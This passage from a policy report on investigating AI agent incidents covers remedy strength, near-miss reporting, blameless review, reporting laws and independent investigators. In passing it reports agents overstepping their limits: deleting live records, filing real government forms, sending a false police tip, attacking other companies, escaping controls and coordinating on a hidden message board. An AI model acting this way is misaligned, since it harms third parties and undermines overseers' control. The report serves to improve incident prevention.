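A count of incidents doesn't show how common a behaviour is, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong. It also can't be used to rank companies fairly. Suppose one company checks all its agents' runs and finds 20 incidents, while another of the same size checks a tenth of its runs and finds 5. If the runs it checked were typical, the second company probably had about 50 incidents in total.

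Definitions of an incident also differ. Sidhu and colleagues note that some include near misses while others require harm, and that nobody has settled whether a repeated failure counts once or many times. Broad categories can hide different causes. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after it misread a stop sign. A database could record both as collisions with the same technical cause.

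Perrow's objection applies here too. If 30 of the 44 incidents had involved an impossible task, impossible tasks would look like a cause, but they might be just as common in ordinary runs. To find out, METR would need to sample runs without incidents from the same companies and weeks.

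## How organisations turn incidents into changes

Once investigators know why the dental agent deleted the patient records, the company still has to make a lasting change. To get from a contained incident to that change, someone has to notice the incident, report it, investigate it, choose a remedy and check that the remedy worked. If any of these steps fails, the original danger can remain.

Organisations can take months to notice an incident or tell those affected. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), written by an executive at a security company, reports that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and that nobody detected it for 72 days. The article adds that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach by its agents. In both cases, outsiders lost weeks in which they could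 have checked their own systems.

A failure can also repeat when people are slow to notice it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The August filings suggest that nobody had noticed the problem in May, or at least that nobody had fixed it.

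Reporting fails when staff don't know whom to tell, or fear what will happen if they do. At OpenAI, responders identified the agents' message board in June, but the leaders of the response still did not know about it in early July. Investigations often fail because investigators stop at the first person or broken part they find, which also limits the remedies anyone considers.

### Strong and weak remedies

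A strong remedy removes a hazard or makes an error impossible, while a weak one asks people to be more careful. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed criteria for sorting hospital recommendations by strength, and *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* applies an adapted version. One of its examples of a strong remedy is altering an electronic record form so that only a doctor of registrar rank or above can authorise changes to the criteria for an emergency call. Medium remedies revise policies or standardise communication, and weak ones rely on training and education.

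The same scale fits the dental company's options.

| Strength | Remedy | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Remind engineers to check which database an agent has emptied | Their attention every time |
| Weak | Tell the agent to stop and ask when a login fails | The agent's obedience |
| Medium | Review which files an agent can reach before giving it new work | A thorough reviewer |
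| Strong | Remove the live login from the shared file | Nobody putting it back |
| Strong | Give agents logins that cannot delete live records | Correct database settings |

Hospitals have used root-cause analysis for decades, and their recommendations often fall near the top of that table. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert et al., 2018) examined 227 analyses from the Australian state of Victoria. It classed 8 per cent of the 1,137 recommendations as strong, 44 per cent as medium and 48 per cent as weak. Seventy-two per cent of the analyses contained no strong recommendation.

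*Our first review*, a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, also found that most recommendations were weak. Hospitals usually responded to incidents attributed to staff behaviour by discussing them at a meeting or retraining the people involved. After one patient received the wrong dose of the antibiotic gentamicin, the analysis listed unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist as a root cause, but did not explain what had been unclear. It recommended sharing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting. *Improvement proposals and actions in medication error reports* covered a larger set of reports and likewise found that most proposals were weak or vague, or named no specific action.

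A likely reason is that a ward can arrange a training session by itself, whereas new equipment or software needs money and senior managers' approval. A recommendation that the investigators' own department can complete is also easier to mark as done.

These studies grade remedies by type rather than measuring their effect. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* reviewed 11 articles on local hospital investigations and found that none had comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. In one of them, local managers rated 277 completed actions and judged that 84 per cent had made things better or much better and none had made things worse, though managers have an interest in favourable ratings. Another study in the review, by Kellogg and colleagues, covered 302 analyses over eight years at one American institution. Training was the most common solution, at 20 per cent,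 and similar incidents kept happening despite repeated investigations.

The comparison with AI holds well for engineers and managers, who forget reminders as readily as nurses do, but less well for models. A developer can give an instruction to every copy of a model at once and measure its effect by rerunning an incident, which no hospital can do with its staff. In OpenAI's rerun, longer instructions and different software greatly reduced attacks. But an instruction works only if the model follows it, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 often carried on despite a reminder once it had taken a few more turns. Disconnecting the test machine works regardless of how the model reasons, as long as the disconnection is complete.

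### Checking that the remedy worked

Serious incidents are rare, so a quiet period after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. If a company averages one serious agent incident a year, the chance of six months without one is e^(−0.5), or about 61 per cent, even if the repair does nothing.

A company can tell sooner whether a repair worked by counting near misses, because there are more of them. If the company also records 20 near misses a year, it should expect about ten in six months. If the repair did nothing, the chance of recording four or fewer would be only about 3 per cent, so a fall that large is good evidence of improvement. This holds only if the company is running as many agents as before and staff are reporting just as diligently, since a drop in either could also lower the count.

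Developers can also test software fixes directly. On 16 October 2026, the US National Security Agency, the standards institute NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, a developer should replay the agent's recorded actions against the new controls before restarting, and confirm that the controls would have caught the agent. This tests the fix against the route the agent took but cannot reveal a new one, such as the second way out that agents found through OpenAI's rebuilt package server.

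The practices add a precaution called training-safe recovery, which has no counterpart in hospitals. If an incident happens while a model is still being trained, the recovery should not reward the behaviour or make it harder to detect. Penalising a model's visible reasoning can do the latter.

### What aviation learned from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

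The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid an FAA fine or suspension, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system had received about two million reports by 2023.

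Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment for reporting their own errors until a 2001 law made reports mandatory, confidential and, with exceptions such as gross negligence, free of penalties. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50 in the first year after the change, according to *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003). The number of actual incidents is very unlikely to have tripled, so most of the increase was probably incidents that controllers would not have reported before. This is good evidence that protecting people from punishment increases reporting, although the law also made reporting compulsory, which may explain part of the increase. The figures do not show how many accidents the reports prevented.

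Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI, though researchers increasingly want one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, counts events that could have caused harm as incidents, even if they did not. The October practices define a control near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an agent breaching its operator's controls. They invite developers to report such events voluntarily to NIST and the National Security Agency.

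Aviation's system would be difficult to copy. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, so removing the company's name from a report may not hide which company it was. Models also change within months, so a lesson about one may go out of date sooner than a lesson about an airport approach. And the agents closest to an incident don't report themselves. In the attack on Hugging Face, a few considered alerting a human, but none did.

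Unlike airlines in 1976, AI companies can search complete records for near misses without waiting for anyone to report them. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, but the search helps other companies only if Anthropic shares what it finds. Anthropic looked for its own break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one, and other airlines could similarly have benefited from United's warning.

### Blameless review and the people nearest the accident

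Many software companies follow aviation in holding "blameless" reviews. John Allspaw, then an executive at the online marketplace Etsy, argued for them in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). The engineer who typed a bad command is often the only person who knows what was on the screen at the time. An engineer who expects punishment will leave out the details that explain the failure, and the company will then fix the wrong thing. Reviewers should assume that an action made sense to the person who took it and find out why.

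*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) provides some evidence for the claim about reporting. Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more recorded errors, apparently because their nurses felt safer discussing them. The sample is small, and the study shows only a correlation.

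One objection is that a review that blames nobody benefits whoever made the worst decision. A manager who cut the testing budget can call the result a "systemic" problem, and a company can offer a frank post-mortem instead of paying compensation or accepting a penalty. Perrow's warning that large, avoidable mistakes cause most accidents strengthens this objection.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even when that person had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots mishandled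 the aircraft, but years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

The Tempe crash fits Elish's argument closely, since prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber. It also shows a limit of that argument, because the operator had far more control than the one in Elish's typical case, and she chose to stream a television show. She was at fault, but that did not excuse Uber, which was also at fault for relying on her without checking the recordings.

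Fewer operators now sit beside each machine, so the nearest target for blame may be a junior employee, as it was in xAI's account of the February 2025 incident, or the model itself. A headline about a "rogue" agent can distract from the people who connected it to the internet.

Just culture is meant to address both failures. Reason described it in the 1990s as an atmosphere in which people feel safe to report errors but know where acceptable conduct ends. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, later proposed that organisations console someone who made an honest slip, coach someone who drifted into a risky habit, and discipline someone who consciously disregarded a serious risk. A common check is to ask whether an equally qualified person in the same position might well have done the same. If so, punishing one employee will not prevent a repeat.

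Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects that the outcome then depends on who draws the line. Managers usually draw it for their subordinates. A fairer version would also put the same question to executives, for instance by asking whether other competent leaders with the same information and warnings would have approved a test. It would leave compensation and law enforcement to bodies separate from the learning review, so that nobody has to choose between understanding an accident and holding a company to account.

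### Reporting duties by December 2026

The duties that apply to AI developers differ widely in what triggers them. The table gives the deadline for a first report.

| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Causal analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | "Without undue delay" | Not specified in the Act |
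| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | The same, with required contents | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Yes, in the final report |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes; the provider must investigate |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
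| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, on California's definition | 72 hours | No |

The final text of *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires the most. Signatories commit to updating an unresolved report at least every four weeks and filing a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must contain a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs and other factors behind them, and any safeguards that failed. Because this wording concentrates on the model, a company could describe in detail why its agent used a live login without examining why managers had extended the agent's work, although a separate item covers the chain of events. Signatories need to report near misses only when they form a pattern connected with a serious incident.

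The EU has postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to stand-alone systems such as AI used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). In its draft form, *Reporting Template* (2025), the European Commission asks providers to include their view of possible root causes in the final report. The law firm Freshfields points out that a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. A company that wants to make a quick repair will therefore need to notify them first.

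Draft guidance on these rules also limits how far a company can blame an incident on the last person involved. According to DLA Piper (2025), the guidance treats AI as a direct cause if the harm would not have happened without the system. Indirect causes also count, such as a wrong analysis of a scan that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

California's definition is much narrower. It covers a breach of a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception counts even if it causes no harm, unless it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think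 tank GovAI. The leading American state law therefore did not require a report of an incident in which hundreds of agents attacked another company. New York will have the same gap, however short its reporting deadline, because it adopts the same definition.

Europe's threshold for reporting incidents is lower but uncertain. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Commission also received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki, where researchers had attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived (ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026)). A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems attack.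 Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, noted that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

All these deadlines depend on a company noticing the problem. The code's clock starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and California's when it discovers the incident, so neither would have shortened the 72 days before anyone noticed the false police tip. A company that searches its records carefully will also have more to report than one that does not. Insiders can partly correct for this by reporting problems themselves. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel that the EU's AI Office runs for staff and contractors of AI companies. The Office can also demand information, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover,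 whichever is higher.

### Who should investigate

A company's own staff already understand its systems and can start investigating within hours. They can also be candid, as Anthropic was when it withdrew its first explanation of the break-ins. But the company decides what to examine and publish, and critics object to this conflict of interest. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* summarises their case.

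Inviting outsiders reduces that conflict but doesn't remove it. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research unredacted transcripts, but it also chose the week they examined and the questions they answered. A company may not reinvite investigators who push too hard, and one with more to hide can choose not to invite any.

Compulsory investigation would solve the problem of access to evidence. In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey proposed a five-member federal board with the power to subpoena evidence and a duty to publish its findings. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, the board would not regulate anyone, and it would run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. It would investigate major incidents affecting federal civilian systems or other systems, especially those that support critical infrastructure, so an escape confined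 to a developer's own network might not qualify. GovAI would go further by requiring independent investigation of sufficiently serious near misses, including those in training and internal use.

A subpoena can obtain documents but cannot make people write them frankly. Hoefer notes that the details most useful for preventing another incident, such as what engineers knew and which safeguards failed, are equally useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. This concern is realistic, since California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on what the company told investigators about losing control of its agents. Lawyers writing for the National Law Review note that the October practices do not mention legal privilege, and they advise companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction. Doing so may protect a company in court, but it gives other developers less to learn from.

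GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which would shield companies from some penalties in return for early and candid reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part. For voluntary schemes, it also suggests a deposit that developers recover gradually by reporting in good faith. Any such protection would need exclusions like those in aviation, so that a company could not escape liability for reckless conduct by reporting it promptly. It should also cover only the report, so that victims could still sue over the event using evidence obtained elsewhere. US law makes a similar distinction for the NTSB, keeping the Board's conclusions about cause out of damages cases but allowing the use of its investigators' factual reports.

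If only a regulator sees an incident report, other developers may repeat the mistake, and outsiders cannot judge whether the remedy was strong. Publishing the facts, causes and remedies while withholding names and exploitable technical details would preserve most of the benefit of full disclosure. But readers would often guess the company's name because so few companies are involved.

Even a respected independent investigator can't ensure that anyone acts on its recommendations. Since 2008, the NTSB has recommended equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. More than a year later, a Senate bill to require the equipment failed in the House by one vote, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). GovAI wants AI developers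 to submit plans for fixing the failures investigators find, and regulators to check that developers carry them out.
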